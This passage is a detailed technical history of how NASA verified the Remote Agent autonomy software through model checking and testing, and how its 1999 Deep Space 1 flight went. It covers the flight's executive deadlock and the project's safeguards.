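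The tests revealed two new bugs. They also indicated that the planner would find no plan for about 0.5% of the possible start times, or about 14 minutes over the two days. The team accepted this risk and prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if the planner failed to find a plan. Both the boundaries and the 0.5% depend on the engineers' analysis of the domain model, so they might not account for an interaction the engineers had missed. The engineers did this work by hand after the planner's model and code had been frozen, but they believed a program could do it throughout development.

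### Model checking the domain models

Separately from the project's own tests, researchers explored whether model checking could find errors in the rules themselves. Each timeline is in only one state at a time, so a model checker can in principle treat a set of timelines as a machine that moves between combinations of states. The rules determine which moves are possible.

Pecheur, Penix and Havelund carried out the first such study in 1998. They translated a small planner model of an autonomous robot by hand for three model checkers: SPIN from Bell Labs, Murphi from Stanford and SMV from Carnegie Mellon. One sample rule in Pecheur's slides relates the robot's task of fixing a hole to the hole's status as fixed. Pecheur reports that the analysis found several flaws that testing had missed.

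SMV took about 0.05 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds for SPIN and Murphi. The rules of a planner usually leave many moves open at any moment, and SPIN and Murphi must examine the resulting states one by one. SMV is a symbolic model checker, so it represents whole sets of states by the logical conditions they share. However, the model in the study was tiny, and the translation covered only part of the planner's language. It left out quantitative time, although durations and deadlines were central to the planner's work on Deep Space 1.

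In *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund (2001) tried to include time by using UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. Their algorithm turned each timeline into an automaton and each kind of token into one of its states. It expressed limits on duration as clock conditions and constraints between timelines as linked transitions.

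They illustrated the method with a rover that collects a rock. The rover can wait at its spacecraft for up to 10 time units, takes 5 to 20 units to drive to the rock, and takes 3 to 9 more to pick it up, so it can have the rock after 8 to 39 units. They used UPPAAL to check whether the rover could ever have the rock. It could, and UPPAAL returned a sequence of states that matched the planner's own plan. The same method could reveal a missing rule by showing that two states that should exclude each other can occur together, or contradictory rules by showing that some state can never occur.

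The example also shows that planning and model checking correspond closely. A planner's goal becomes a property for the model checker to test, and the sequence of states it returns is a plan. For this reason, Khatib and colleagues suggested using UPPAAL to check the planner's engine independently. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) applies the correspondence in the other direction, using a model checker to generate multi-step plans for a real robot to avoid obstacles. This does not establish whether the model of the robot's surroundings is right.

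Size was the main obstacle to verifying the flown planner. Khatib and colleagues write that complete planning models are much too complex to translate, so someone would first have to build simplified versions. They report no results for the Deep Space 1 model.

Livingstone's models were much easier to check. Pecheur and Simmons, in *From Livingstone to SMV*, describe a program that automatically translated the models into SMV and converted SMV's error traces back into Livingstone's terms, so an engineer could use the program without learning SMV. The model of a valve, for example, had four modes: open, closed, stuck open and stuck closed. In closed mode the flow had to be off, and a command to open the valve led either to open mode or to a fault.

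They mostly checked the models for gaps and contradictions. For each mode of a component, exactly one of the conditions for moving to a next mode should hold at every step. The model is inconsistent if two hold at once and incomplete if none does. They also checked that each mode could be reached. The Deep Space 1 models ran to several thousand lines, and they found several minor bugs in them that extensive testing had missed.

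The method worked at this scale because Livingstone's models described sensor readings with a few values, such as "low" or "high", and changed in discrete steps. Pecheur and Simmons report that SMV could handle a later model, for a plant to produce rocket propellant on Mars, in less than a minute even though it had 10<sup>50</sup> states, all within three steps of the start. These checks show whether a model is consistent, but not whether Livingstone will correctly diagnose a given fault.

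### Plans that no planner would produce

Later researchers applied model checking to larger planning models. *Automated testing of planning models* (2009) describes a tool that translates such models for SPIN. On a model as large as a real mission's, SPIN could explore a large part of the possible plans and verify with high probability that none was unsafe. This method gives less certainty than a proof, but it covers far more plans than a few hundred tests can.

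Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat were more skeptical about translation in *PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains* (2009). Features such as durations and costs are hard to express in a model checker's language, and the models may be too large to search completely. A model checker can also confirm a rule only because the situation the rule covers never arises. For example, the rule that a rover must store its instruments while moving holds if the rover never moves.

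Their alternative was to use the planner itself for testing. Their tool turns a safety rule into additional goals, some of which require a plan that breaks the rule. If the planner finds such a plan, the domain model contains an error. If it doesn't, the rule may hold, or the planner may have missed a plan that breaks it. Missed plans would have been a real concern with the Remote Agent, because its search rules discarded some alternatives altogether.

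Another objection, from Shrinah and Eder (2018) in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, is that a model checker may report dangers that no sound planner would create. It normally looks for any sequence of actions that violates a safety property, whereas a planner considers only sequences that achieve its goal. Engineers may respond to these reports by adding unnecessary restrictions to the domain model, which could block useful plans or introduce new errors.

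One example is a diver who has to photograph a location in an underwater cave and return to the surface. Each swim uses a tank of air, and so does taking the photograph. A model checker that ignores the goal finds that the diver can enter with one tank, swim to the location and have no air left to return. But no sound planner would propose this, because the diver neither takes the photograph nor gets back to the surface.

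Their remedy is to include the goal in the search. If *p* is the safety property and *g* is the goal, they ask the model checker to verify

¬(F ¬*p* ∧ F *g*)

where F means "at some point". The formula rules out any sequence that both violates *p* and achieves *g*, so a counterexample has to do both. They also block all further actions once the diver has achieved the goal, since a planner would stop there. With these changes, an exhaustive search by SPIN found no dangerous plan for the diver.

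Shrinah and Eder acknowledge that each result from the remedy holds for only one goal and one initial state, and only for planners that never include unnecessary actions. The Remote Agent's planner returned the first plan it found, so it would not necessarily have met this last condition. A sequence that is harmless for one goal because no planner would choose it may be part of a valid plan for another, so the team would have had to repeat the check whenever the goals changed. The goals did change two months before the flight, and operators could also edit them by radio.

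## What did model checking find in the executive in 1997?

These studies all dealt with domain models, but NASA's researchers had first examined the executive, an ordinary program with many threads. In April and May 1997, shortly after the project reduced the Remote Agent to an experiment, a new verification group at Ames modeled part of the executive and used SPIN to search the model for errors. Havelund and colleagues report that the search revealed five.

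The group had only a couple of months and aimed to find errors rather than prove the code correct. Havelund and Visser write in *Program Model Checking as a New Trend* that the group decided against theorem provers, which help an expert construct a mathematical proof about a program, because they would have taken too long. The group chose SPIN because its input language looks like a programming language and its models can create new processes while they run, as the executive did.

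### How SPIN works

Gerard Holzmann developed SPIN, whose users write their models in PROMELA (Protocol Meta Language). In *Using SPIN*, Holzmann explains that a model leaves out everything that has no bearing on the properties being checked, and adds things that a program normally lacks, such as a statement of those properties and worst-case assumptions about the program's surroundings. A useful model of the executive, for example, has to include something that can make the hardware fail at any moment.

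A PROMELA model consists of processes, which represent threads. Each process is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A state consists of the process's position in its code and the values of its variables. SPIN combines the processes into one large automaton, called their product, by interleaving their steps. Any process that can take a step may go next. Because the processes may run at any relative speeds, the product includes orders that would almost never occur on a real computer.

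*High-level Data Races*, by Artho, Havelund and Biere, gives a simple example of what can go wrong. Two threads each add 1 to a shared counter by loading its value into a private copy, adding 1 to the copy, and storing the result back in the counter. If the counter starts at 0, it should end at 2.

Two threads with *m* and *n* steps can interleave in (*m* + *n*)! / (*m*! *n*!) ways. With three steps each, there are 6! / (3! 3!) = 20 orders. The counter ends at 2 only if one thread finishes before the other starts, which happens in 2 of the 20 orders. In the other 18, both threads load 0 and both store 1.

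SPIN does not need to try all 20. The addition affects only a thread's private copy, so its timing relative to the other thread's steps makes no difference. In such cases SPIN explores one order and skips the equivalent ones, a technique called partial-order reduction. If each thread adds immediately after loading, six orders remain:

| Order of steps | Final value |
|---|---|
| A loads, A stores, B loads, B stores | 2 |
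| A loads, B loads, A stores, B stores | 1 |
| A loads, B loads, B stores, A stores | 1 |
| B loads, A loads, A stores, B stores | 1 |
| B loads, A loads, B stores, A stores | 1 |
| B loads, B stores, A loads, A stores | 2 |

SPIN searches depth-first. It follows one order to its end, then backs up to the most recent point where a different process could have moved and continues from there. The four faulty orders all pass through a state in which both threads have loaded 0 and neither has stored anything. SPIN records this state, so it does not repeat the search from there when a second order leads to it.

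Remembering states matters more as programs grow. Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, but they have only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions in their code. Three such threads can interleave in about 5.6 trillion ways. Each combination of positions can occur with different variable values, which multiplies the number of states, so models need few variables with small ranges.

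The user can state a requirement as an assertion, a condition that must be true whenever the program reaches a certain point. In the example, an assertion at the end would require the counter to equal 2. SPIN would find that the assertion can fail and would produce an error trace, such as "A loads, B loads, A stores, B stores", which the user can replay in a simulator. SPIN builds the product as it searches, so it can report an error long before it has constructed every state.

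Some requirements concern the future and do not fit into an assertion. For these, SPIN uses linear temporal logic (LTL), in which □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". The formula

□(*P* → ◇*Q*)

requires that whenever *P* is true, *Q* is true at that moment or later. No single state can violate this formula, because *Q* might still become true afterward. A counterexample has to be a run that continues forever without *Q*. Since the model has a finite number of states, SPIN can look for a path that leads into a loop.

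SPIN checks the formula by turning its negation into a Büchi automaton, which reads an infinite run and accepts it if the automaton can keep returning to a marked state. The automaton starts in an unmarked state. It may move to the marked state when *P* is true and *Q* is false, and it may stay there only while *Q* remains false. SPIN runs this automaton in step with the model. A loop that keeps the automaton in its marked state forever is a counterexample. If no such loop exists, the model satisfies the formula.

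### Locks, a database and a daemon

The executive had three layers: core services for running many tasks at once, engine modules such as the one that ran plans, and task programs written for Deep Space 1. The group modeled the core services, which were part of ESL and consisted of about 3,000 lines of Lisp.

A task often needed certain conditions to hold while it ran. A task that took pictures, for example, needed the camera on, while another task might need it off. To prevent such conflicts, a task first had to lock each condition it needed in a shared lock table. While one task had "camera on" locked, no other task could request "camera off". After locking a condition, the task brought it about, for example by switching the camera on, and set a flag in the table to mark it as achieved.

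The hardware could still change unexpectedly. The executive therefore kept a database of everything that currently held on board, based on sensor readings. If the table listed a condition as locked and achieved but the database showed that it did not hold, the condition had broken. Three possible entries show how the comparison works:

| Locked condition | Achieved | State in the database | Result |
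|---|---|---|---|
| Camera on | Yes | Camera on | Consistent |
| Engine in standby | No | Engine off | Consistent, because the task is still working on it |
| Pointing at an asteroid | Yes | Pointing elsewhere | Broken |

A daemon, which is a background thread that sleeps until it is needed, made this comparison. Events such as a new lock or a change in the database woke it. If it found a broken condition, it started a recovery and interrupted the tasks that depended on the condition. In outline, its code was a short loop:

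```
repeat forever:
    compare the lock table with the database
    if a condition has broken, start recovery
    if no new event has occurred:
        wait for an event
```

An event could also occur while the daemon was busy with the comparison. To catch such events, the executive kept a counter for each type of event and increased it at every signal. Before going to sleep, the daemon checked whether the count had changed since it last recorded it, and if so, went through the loop again. This kept the daemon from missing signals during most of its loop.

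The PROMELA model was about 500 lines long. It kept the operations on the lock table and left out most other details of the program. It included only a few tasks and conditions, to limit the number of states.

### The two requirements

The researchers asked the engineers what the code was supposed to guarantee and derived two requirements from the answers.

The release property says that a task releases all of its locks before it terminates. The researchers expressed it as an assertion at the end of each task. An equivalent formula in temporal logic is:

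□(*task has terminated* → *task holds no locks*)

The abort property says that if the database comes to disagree with an entry in the lock table, every task that relies on that lock will terminate, either by itself or because the daemon aborts it. The researchers expressed it as:

□(*condition broken* → ◇*dependent tasks informed*)

SPIN can also look for deadlocks without a formula, by searching for states in which no process can move. But Holzmann points out that some processes are supposed to wait for input indefinitely, so the user has to mark the points where waiting is acceptable. The daemon spent most of its time asleep, so a search for stuck processes could not have shown whether it had nothing to do or had missed an event, whereas the abort property does.

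The formula does not set a deadline, however. SPIN considers only the order of steps, not how long they take, so a daemon that reported a failed camera an hour late would still satisfy the formula.

The model violated both requirements. Havelund and colleagues list one error that broke the release property, three that broke the abort property, and a minor inefficiency in which some code ran twice. Havelund and Visser leave out the inefficiency and count four errors, all classical concurrency errors that arise when threads interleave in unexpected ways.

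### The missed wake-up

One of the errors was in the last two lines of the daemon's loop. The daemon first tested whether there had been a new event and then went to sleep, but another thread could run between these two steps. Suppose that a task is using the camera and that the executive has counted seven events so far:

| Step | What happens | Events counted | Total recorded by the daemon |
|---|---|---|---|
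| 1 | The daemon compares the table with the database and finds no problem | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | The daemon compares the two totals, finds them equal and decides to wait | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | The camera switches off, the database changes, and a signal goes out | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | The daemon carries out its decision and goes to sleep | 8 | 7 |

The signal in step 3 had no effect on the daemon, because it could only wake a sleeping thread and the daemon was still awake. The counter increased, but the daemon had already made its comparison, so the task continued as if the camera were on.

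The interval between steps 2 and 4 is very short on a real computer, so a test would have to produce a hardware change at almost exactly the right moment. SPIN doesn't depend on this timing, because it checks this order of steps like any other.

The researchers suggested putting the test and the wait into one critical section, so that no event could come between them. If an event came before the test, the totals would differ and the daemon would repeat the loop. If it came after the daemon had fallen asleep, the signal would wake the daemon. The critical section must end at the moment the daemon falls asleep, or the other threads could not run and signal to it.

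Holzmann warns PROMELA users about a similar error. A process may check that a message channel has room and then send a message, but another process can fill the channel between the two steps. PROMELA lets the user declare the steps "atomic", which has the same effect as a critical section.

If the daemon missed a wake-up, the next event would wake it, and it would then detect the broken condition. The delay would be short if events were frequent. The flight error followed the same pattern in another part of the executive, but no later signal came.

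### The other errors

The error that broke the release property occurred while a task was giving up a lock. Again using the camera as an example:

1. A task has finished taking pictures and begins to release its lock on "camera on".
2. Before it has removed the lock, the camera fails. The table still lists the condition as locked and achieved, so the condition counts as broken.
3. The daemon interrupts the task, as the abort property requires.
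4. The task terminates immediately and leaves the lock in the table.

Any other task that needs the camera off will now find the condition locked by a task that no longer exists. Havelund and colleagues call this error "particularly nasty" because the programmers had guarded against it everywhere except in the code that releases the locks. A task interrupted at any other point would release its locks before terminating. The error also shows that the two requirements could conflict in practice, since the daemon caused a violation of one by carrying out the other.

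Besides the missed wake-up, two other pieces of code violated the abort property. Havelund and colleagues do not describe them in their paper on the two analyses, but one is probably an error that Artho and colleagues explain in detail. It concerns the flag that marks a condition as achieved:

1. A task locks "camera on" and switches the camera on. The flag is still false.
2. Before the task can set the flag, the camera fails and the database changes.
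3. The daemon wakes and compares the table with the database. Because the flag is false, it concludes that the camera does not have to be on yet, and it reports no problem.
4. The task sets the flag to true and starts work without a functioning camera.

This time the daemon receives its signal and responds correctly to what is in the table. A lock on each access to the table also prevents two threads from changing an entry at the same time. The error arises because the task changes the table in two separate operations, while the daemon is written as if the entries it reads were always consistent with each other. Artho and colleagues write that people initially thought such an error would be hard to find without exploring every possible execution.

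The error was also hard to repair. Achieving the condition and setting the flag in a single critical section would fix it, but achieving a condition can take several clock cycles, and the other threads would be unable to use the lock table during that time. As with the missed wake-up, the daemon would detect the problem at the next event, so the danger depended on the time between events.

The inefficiency may have come from the way the daemon counted events. In the published version of its loop, an event wakes the daemon, which compares the table with the database. The daemon then checks the event total, which has changed because of that same event, so it makes a second, unnecessary comparison before going back to sleep. This fits the brief description of code that ran twice. The extra comparison would have used a little processor time without endangering the spacecraft.

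### The cost of building the model

Havelund and colleagues report that SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states across different versions of the model. Each run took between 0.5 and 20 seconds and used 2 to 7 megabytes of memory.

Two researchers spent six weeks building the model, or 12 person-weeks, while checking it took about one week. Pecheur puts the modeling at about 1.5 work-months, perhaps because he counted calendar time. He adds that the first models were too detailed for SPIN to handle.

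Havelund and Visser divide the work into three problems. The researchers had to understand the Lisp code, which was undocumented and used many layers of macros (shorthand that expands into longer code). They also had to express it in PROMELA, a much less powerful language, and decide what to leave out. To their surprise, deciding what to leave out was the easiest. They concluded that the study might have taken a day if a tool had translated the code automatically and the programmer had done the checking with some help in simplifying the model. The group began to develop such tools afterward, starting with Java PathFinder.

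Pecheur is more cautious about leaving the work to programmers. He argues that the executive's designers would have had much less trouble modeling their own code, but would have struggled to learn SPIN and to make the model small enough.

According to Havelund, Lowry and Penix (2001), in *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*, the study also helped motivate the addition of inline procedures to SPIN, which let users write a fragment of PROMELA once and use it in several places. A translator working from Lisp, where programs consist largely of functions calling one another, would have noticed their absence.

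### What the search could miss

SPIN exhaustively searched only the model, which Havelund and colleagues had made by simplifying the executive's Lisp code through informal reasoning. They did not prove that every error in the code would also appear in the model, and they acknowledge that they may have left some out. Simplification can also create false alarms, but every error they found in the model was also in the program.

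The researchers built the model before they had formulated any requirements. This made omissions somewhat more likely, since a verification model, as Pecheur describes it, captures the features relevant to the requirements. They kept the important operations on the lock table, which was enough to expose several violations, but the simplification could have removed an error that depended on other parts of the core services.

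The small number of tasks and conditions was another limitation. Pecheur notes that a property can hold for a system with four components and fail for one with five, so he regards model checking mainly as a way to prove systems wrong. An error trace can be compared with the actual code, but a search that finds no errors leaves some doubt about whether the system is correct.

The result also applied only to the core services and to two requirements. The group did not check the code that ran plans or the programs for individual tasks. The study was meant to evaluate model checking, not to approve the executive for flight.

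### The developers' verdict

The executive's developers confirmed that the errors were real. Pecheur reports that they considered four of the five important and believed traditional testing would not have found them. Nobody checked this by testing the same version of the code for the same length of time. Their belief is plausible, though, because each of the errors described in detail occurs only when an event falls between two particular steps.

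The developers also said the study had found a major design flaw. According to the abstract of the researchers' April 1998 report, reprinted in a SPIN newsletter on the software archive Netlib, the flaw was still unresolved about a year after the study.

In contrast, *Model Checking Programs*, by Visser, Havelund and colleagues, describes the errors as programming mistakes, such as forgotten critical sections, rather than design errors. That description fits the missed wake-up, which the programmers could fix by protecting two adjacent steps. It fits the late flag less well, because a simple critical section would have blocked the lock table while the hardware responded. If the developers had the late flag in mind, this difficulty would explain why they had not resolved the flaw a year later.

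## What happened in flight, and what kept the spacecraft safe?

When the Remote Agent was uploaded to Deep Space 1 in May 1999, its executive contained an error that no one on the project knew about. The project had allowed for such errors by limiting what the Remote Agent could do to the spacecraft and ensuring that both the flight software and ground controllers could take back control.

### Protections around the Remote Agent

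The RAX manager, a flight software task, handled all communication between the Remote Agent and the rest of the flight software. It passed along the executive's commands and sent sensor readings back. It also started the Remote Agent's Lisp program and could shut it down. To do so, it first cut off all communication, so that no further commands could get out, and then stopped the program. Nayak and colleagues write that this tight control was important in convincing the project that ground controllers could easily recover the spacecraft.

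Either the ground or the onboard fault protection could disable the Remote Agent with a single command. According to Bernard and colleagues, this left only two ways for the Remote Agent to endanger the spacecraft: using too much memory, processor time or downlink capacity, or issuing an improper command.

To test the risk to resources, the team had the Remote Agent run a script designed to consume them. The project had assigned the Remote Agent 32 of the computer's 128 megabytes of memory, and its normal use peaked at about 29 megabytes in testing.

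Improper commands were harder to rule out. Subsystem engineers reviewed records of what the Remote Agent had done in the expected scenarios, and a program checked the commands against the flight rules. These checks could cover only the plans the team had rehearsed.

The onboard fault protection served as a backup. The team set the Remote Agent to respond to faults at slightly lower thresholds than the flight software did, which gave it the first chance to solve a problem. If the Remote Agent took too long, the flight software would shut it down and handle the fault itself. Livingstone could also request an end to the experiment. Its domain model included power switches that the Remote Agent never operated, so that it could detect when the power system was in a state outside the experiment's scope.

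Most of these protections responded to hardware problems or harmful actions, so an executive that stopped sending commands while the hardware was healthy would not necessarily trigger any of them.

### A shorter test

The team originally prepared two scenarios. The first was a 12-hour run to build the project's confidence. The executive would carry out a plan made on the ground, photograph asteroids and handle a simulated sensor fault, without using the ion engine. The second was a six-day run with onboard planning and about four days of thrust.

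In March 1999, the project imposed two new restrictions. The six-day scenario required the Remote Agent to switch the camera off after each use, but the project ruled this out because it was concerned about thermal effects. It also limited thrust to about 12 hours to keep the spacecraft on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The team responded with the two-day scenario.

The team used one of the planned tests to keep the camera on. The six-day scenario called for simulating a camera switch stuck in the "on" position and later removing the fault. In the two-day scenario, the team left the simulated fault in place throughout, so the Remote Agent could not switch the camera off.

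The project had reserved three weeks for the experiment, starting on May 10. By May 4, operators had installed a flight software change that the Remote Agent needed, and two days later they began to transmit the Remote Agent itself. Its compressed program file was 4.7 megabytes, which would take more than ten hours to send at the uplink rate of about 1 kilobit per second, even without interruptions.

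During the transmission, the spacecraft detected a problem and entered its safe standby configuration. *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999), the public diary of the mission's chief engineer, reports that a disruption had cut off a transmission just before. Such disruptions had never caused trouble on the spacecraft, and the cause was still unknown on May 15. Operators restored normal operation within a day, but entering standby had deleted the software change, and they did not finish reinstalling it until May 11.

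The recovery took time away from preparations for the asteroid encounter, so the project took back the third week as well, which left only the week of May 17. The project agreed to skip the 12-hour run so that the two-day test would have as much time as possible.

Nayak and colleagues call the decision to skip the shorter run strong evidence of the project's confidence in the Remote Agent, but the lack of time explains it at least as well. The decision meant that the Remote Agent's first flight was also its most demanding. It probably made little difference to the deadlock, which had not occurred in thousands of opportunities on the ground and was unlikely to appear in one more rehearsal.

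### May 17: an unexpected search and a stuck camera

At 11:04 am Pacific Daylight Time on Monday, May 17, a telemetry packet confirmed that the two-day scenario had started. Deep Space 1 was about 120 million kilometers away, and a radio signal took more than 13 minutes to get there and back. In a JPL news release that day, *computer program assumes spacecraft command*, Nayak said the test would include "unexpected problems" to see whether the Remote Agent could get the mission back on track without human intervention.

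The first surprise came while the onboard planner was working on its first plan. The ground team's plot of the search showed much more backtracking than the ground planner had needed the day before, under what the team believed were the same conditions.

This worried the team, because the late problems in testing had mostly involved searches that backtracked until time ran out. This search, however, returned a correct plan. The team later found that the spacecraft's asteroid file differed from the testbed's, so the two planners had been solving slightly different problems.

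Bernard and colleagues count this in the planner's favor, since it had coped with a last-minute change in its goals. They also admit that their own discomfort resembled the objections of autonomy's critics, and they think operators should not expect to predict everything an autonomous system does. This combination of pictures was new to the planner, but tests had covered how it handled each picture goal individually, and they argue that such tests can support confidence in how it handles the goals together.

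The planner's test record only partly supports this argument. In some tests, the planner failed to finish in time because of combinations of values that were harmless separately. A single success with an unfamiliar file shows only that the planner could handle that file. The mismatch was also a mistake in preparing the flight.

The executive then began carrying out the plan and ran into the simulated camera fault. It tried several times to switch the camera off, but the camera stayed on, so the executive abandoned the plan. The planner produced a new one that left the camera on and allowed for the extra power it used. By the time Rayman updated the log at 8:15 that evening, the Remote Agent was carrying out the new plan.

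The Remote Agent turned the spacecraft toward one asteroid after another and took the navigation pictures. Controllers could not communicate with the spacecraft during this imaging. The Remote Agent then turned the spacecraft to the direction for thrust, made the preparations and started the ion engine. By this point, it had completed at least 70% of its test objectives.

### The engine command that never came

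At about 7:00 on Tuesday morning, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not sent the expected command for the ion engine to stop thrusting. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), a reprint of JPL's status report, reports that parts of the Remote Agent were still running at that point, but the component that issued commands had suspended operation.

The spacecraft was healthy, so the operations team had time. The team decided to leave the Remote Agent running and avoid any action that might disturb the evidence. This was sensible because shutting down the Lisp program would have destroyed the current state of the executive's threads.

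The Remote Agent's telemetry was well suited to this kind of problem because it included a separate packet for each significant event, such as the start of a plan step, a change in Livingstone's estimate of a component's state, or a message between components. Bernard and colleagues write that the team immediately knew the Remote Agent was still running. The team could also rule out that the executive had deliberately aborted the plan or had merely failed to send one command. The remaining explanation was that the executive had stopped carrying out the plan in some way its designers had not anticipated.

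The ground program that showed the plan's progress on timelines had started as a debugging tool and could not handle missing packets, so during the experiment it sometimes showed the executive's activity incorrectly. Many packets could also be understood only together with earlier ones. A simpler display listed the packets in order and marked gaps in their numbering, which helped the team tell whether an event had not happened or had not been reported.

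The deadlock had blocked the plan, but the executive could still respond to low-level commands. The team used these to investigate, and Rayman reports that some of them provided clues to the cause. By late afternoon, the team had traced the problem to a missing critical section in the code that ran plans. At 4:10 pm, a command from the ground halted the experiment.

According to the technical reports, engineers worked out the cause of the deadlock, while the Remote Agent recorded its events and answered queries. Livingstone could not recognize a deadlock between the executive's threads because its domain model covered only hardware. In its news release of June 7, JPL gave the software more credit, stating that the Remote Agent had itself provided all the clues. Muscettola said that it had supplied a list of possible reasons for the bug.

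The ion engine turned off before the team understood the problem well enough to repair it. Rayman explains that the shutdown came from a back-up command, which the Remote Agent had issued when it started the engine. This command was probably connected with a timer that Bernard and colleagues list among the executive's activities for the engine. The timer was meant to stop the thrust after a maximum time. Because the Remote Agent had sent the command in advance, the shutdown did not depend on the rest of the plan.

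The simple back-up command covered a case that the more elaborate protections did not. The onboard fault protection did not intervene because there was no hardware fault to respond to. People on the ground noticed the problem when an event they expected did not happen. Before the flight, the team had prepared a file of predicted events so that specialists would know when to be at their stations, and Remote Agent staff monitored the experiment around the clock. Without this close monitoring, a spacecraft might have remained idle until its next scheduled contact with Earth.

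The timing also affects what the flight can show about the Remote Agent's endurance. The first part of the experiment ran from 11:00 am on Monday until 4:10 pm on Tuesday, or about 29 hours, the figure JPL gave. The executive was stuck by 7:00 am on Tuesday, so it made no progress on its plan for at least nine of those hours. It had carried out plans for at most about 20 of the planned 48 hours, including time spent waiting for the planner.

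### Why the repair stayed on the ground

Once the team knew the cause, it quickly wrote a patch. It also designed a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives, with ion thrust, three simulated faults and two back-to-back plans. The team built the scenario and tested it with the patch on the Papabed testbed overnight, in about ten hours. On Wednesday it presented both to the Deep Space 1 project.

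The project accepted the scenario but rejected the patch because it thought the patch had not been tested enough, so the Remote Agent would fly again with a known error.

This was consistent with how the team's change control board had treated other errors since January 1999. Developers had to show the board the lines of code they wanted to change. Between January and April, 91 new problem reports still came in, partly because the team had only recently begun to run the Remote Agent with the real flight software.

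Fixing one error could introduce another, and even a good fix meant that earlier tests had been run on a slightly different program. Repeating all the tests became harder as the flight approached, so the board often had to choose between a modified program with little evidence that it worked as a whole and an unmodified one with a known error.

Nayak and colleagues describe the board's rejection rate as rising steadily, but their figures suggest a sudden change near the end:

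| Change requests, in order | Rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First 46 | 10 | 22% |
| Next 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Last 10 | 6 | 60% |

The deadlock differed from many of the errors that the board had decided to leave unfixed. If a certain set of goals made the planner's search too slow, the team could choose other goals, but it had no comparable way to avoid an unlucky order of steps in the executive. It could only shorten the flight, which gave the threads fewer chances to deadlock, and develop and test a procedure that would still have achieved most of the objectives if the deadlock had happened again.

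The project also judged that a repeat was very unlikely, because the deadlock had never occurred on the ground. Muscettola mentioned about 3,000 runs in JPL's June release. If the chance of a deadlock in each run is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent runs is

(1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>

For *p* = 0.001, this is about 5%. The ground record therefore suggests a risk below one in a thousand per run, if the flight resembled the ground runs.

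But the deadlock had occurred on the first flight, which would have been very unlikely if the risk were one in a thousand. The other possibility was that timing on the spacecraft made the deadlock more likely there, in which case the ground record was a poor guide to the second flight. The project's decision not to patch the software is easier to defend by comparing the consequences of another deadlock with those of a faulty patch. The first deadlock had left the spacecraft healthy, the operators knew what to look for, and the new test would last only six hours. A faulty patch could have failed in a way no one had seen before.

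Bernard and colleagues find the rejection of the patch unsurprising. They are more impressed that the project accepted a new scenario within days, which they see as further evidence of confidence in the Remote Agent. The two decisions are consistent, because new goals were an ordinary input for the planner, while the patch changed the executive's engine. The idea of a short follow-up test was also not entirely new, since Rayman had announced a brief experiment for later in the week on the first evening, before anything had gone wrong.

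Rayman wrote in his public log on May 19 that there was not enough time to fix the bug and continue that week. According to the technical reports, a patch already existed. Both statements can be true if fixing the bug includes testing the patch properly, but readers of the log could not have known that the project had considered a finished patch and rejected it.

### May 21: three simulated faults and a real one

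The six-hour scenario began on Friday morning, May 21. The deadlock did not recur, and the Remote Agent responded correctly to all three simulated faults. Rayman describes the faults in the log entry for May 23.

In one of them, an electronics unit appeared to have failed, and the Remote Agent restored it by reactivating it. In another, a sensor gave a false reading, and Livingstone correctly diagnosed a fault in the sensor rather than in the device it measured. It could do this because its domain model represented sensors as components that could fail.

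The last simulated fault was a small thruster stuck closed. The team designed the test so that Livingstone would use the error in the spacecraft's orientation to narrow the fault to a pair of thruster valves. It did not have to identify which valve was stuck, because the same change of control mode would work around a fault in either. In flight, the Remote Agent switched to a mode that did not depend on the failed thruster.

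A real fault appeared when it was time to start the ion engine. The executive sent the preparatory commands in sequence, waiting for confirmation that the engine had reached each state before moving on to the next. The engine behaved correctly, but one confirmation was lost somewhere between the flight software and the RAX manager. This left the Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state, and it stopped the start-up and carried on with the rest of the plan.

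The team again used telemetry to narrow down the problem, and soon established that a message from one of the monitors, the programs that turned sensor data into simple values, had either not been sent or not arrived. Nayak and colleagues wrote in their 1999 paper that the cause was still under investigation on May 28. Bernard and colleagues had still not determined it when they wrote their report for a symposium in February 2000.

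The team had known that the Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. If the monitors had repeated their current values at regular intervals, the next message would have corrected the wrong estimate, but the team had considered such repetition beyond the scope of the experiment. The executive's threads had a similar weakness, in that a single lost signal could have a lasting effect because nothing repeated it.

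Bernard and colleagues write that the wrong estimate "fortunately" proved benign. This was partly because the Remote Agent did not try to start the engine without confirmation that it was ready, and partly because none of the remaining tests required thrust. A lost message could be more serious if it kept the Remote Agent from detecting a fault, or if the plan included a maneuver that could not be delayed. None of the experiment's protections would have detected the wrong estimate, because the flight software had the correct state for the engine and the engine was healthy.

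### Did the experiment meet all its objectives?

According to both technical reports, the Remote Agent achieved 100% of its validation objectives, an estimated 70% before the deadlock and the rest on May 21. The claim is defensible by the project's own criteria, because each of the 13 objectives was to demonstrate an ability and none required finishing the two-day scenario.

The Remote Agent did not carry out a full period of engine thrust as planned on either May 18 or May 21, although thrust was one of the two goals it had received from the ground. On the first day, it started the engine but did not send the planned command to stop it. On the second, it did not complete the start-up. The team had included thrust in the six-hour scenario, which it designed to demonstrate the remaining objectives. Rayman acknowledges that thrusting was the only planned activity that did not take place on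 May 21, but argues that it was unnecessary because the Remote Agent had already activated the engine earlier in the week.

That reasoning is sound if the goal is to show that the software can do something once, but it provides little evidence of how reliably the software would do it on a longer mission. The Remote Agent ran twice in space, and a software fault affected both runs.

The simulated faults were a fairer test of what the designers had set out to build than the real ones were. All four were hardware faults of kinds that the Remote Agent's domain models described, and it handled them correctly. The two real faults arose in software, one inside the executive and the other in its connection to the flight software. Recovering from the deadlock took a team of engineers most of a day.

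The mission regarded a diagnosed failure as a valuable result, and JPL's web page on the technology accordingly presents the diagnosis of the deadlock as one of the flight's benefits. The page also correctly places the bug in the executive. The lost message was less satisfactory by the mission's standard, because no one found its cause.

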